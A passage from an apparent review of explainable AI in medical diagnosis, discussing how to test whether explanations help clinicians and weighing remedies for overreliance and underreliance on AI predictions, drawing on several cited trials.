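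A fairer test could use a single self-explaining network, such as a BagNet. Some clinicians would see the BagNet's own boxes, and others would see boxes drawn by a post-hoc explainer for the same network. The predictions would be identical, so any difference between the groups would come from the explanations. A third group could see randomly placed boxes. If those worked as well as the BagNet's own, faithfulness could not explain the benefit. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

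### Overreliance and its remedies

Developers often hope that explanations will increase trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in skin cancer diagnosis, and a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports a gain in accuracy too. Increased trust alone is an ambiguous result, because it leads clinicians to accept more wrong predictions as well as more right ones. Clinicians' stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites 2021 research in which clinicians expressed doubts about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

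Most proposed remedies for overreliance try to make people think before they accept a prediction. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", such as making doctors wait thirty seconds for the AI's diagnosis or commit to their own before they see it. They also discuss "frictional AI", which might show several possible diagnoses or explanations instead of one. These measures slow doctors down. The ophthalmologists with boxes took 11.7 seconds per photograph, so a thirty-second wait would more than triple the time and cancel the clearest benefit found in that study. Asking for a diagnosis first adds less delay, but doctors in a hurry may enter a token answer.

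Changing what the software displays is less disruptive. In Kayser and colleagues' trial, adding a heatmap to the text removed much of the overreliance caused by the text alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared explanations with a display of the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. On visual tasks, the prediction itself produced most of the gain and no format was significantly better than another, although people recovered from the AI's errors slightly more often when they saw probabilities. On verbal logic problems, written explanations from a language model worked best. Readers can check the steps of a logical argument from the text, but to check a sentence about a shadow on an X-ray, they also have to look at the X-ray.

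A warning about a specific weakness may help people catch errors more than a general reminder to be careful. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study judged a flawed dog-breed model more harshly after a warning about shortcuts, at least when the explanation let them test for a named concept. Clinicians in a trial like Jabbour and colleagues' might benefit from knowing that a model tends to overestimate the probability of one disease in older patients. Developers can give such a warning only if they have already found the bias, and in that case they should usually correct the model.

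Remedies that slow clinicians down or make them more sceptical in every case could backfire, because clinicians might avoid accepting a few wrong predictions but reject a larger number of correct ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found underreliance to be more common than overreliance, though this varied by context. With only the AI score, Senoner and colleagues' radiologists each rejected about 12 correct predictions and accepted about two wrong ones. With heatmaps, they still rejected about eight correct predictions and accepted two or three wrong ones. Nicolson and colleagues' clinicians under-relied about twice as often as they over-relied once they had explanations.

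A more targeted remedy would ask for extra scrutiny only when a particular prediction seems doubtful. Warning signs may include disagreement between FLINT's two models, a poor fit in LIME's weighted sum, or a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Software could then withhold the explanation or ask for a second reader. None of the trials above tested this, and it would not catch a model like Jabbour and colleagues' biased one if its errors looked like ordinary, confident predictions.

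Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that correct advice with an explanation helped doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays, while specialists did not improve significantly. The doctors who benefit most from explanations are therefore also likely to be the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.
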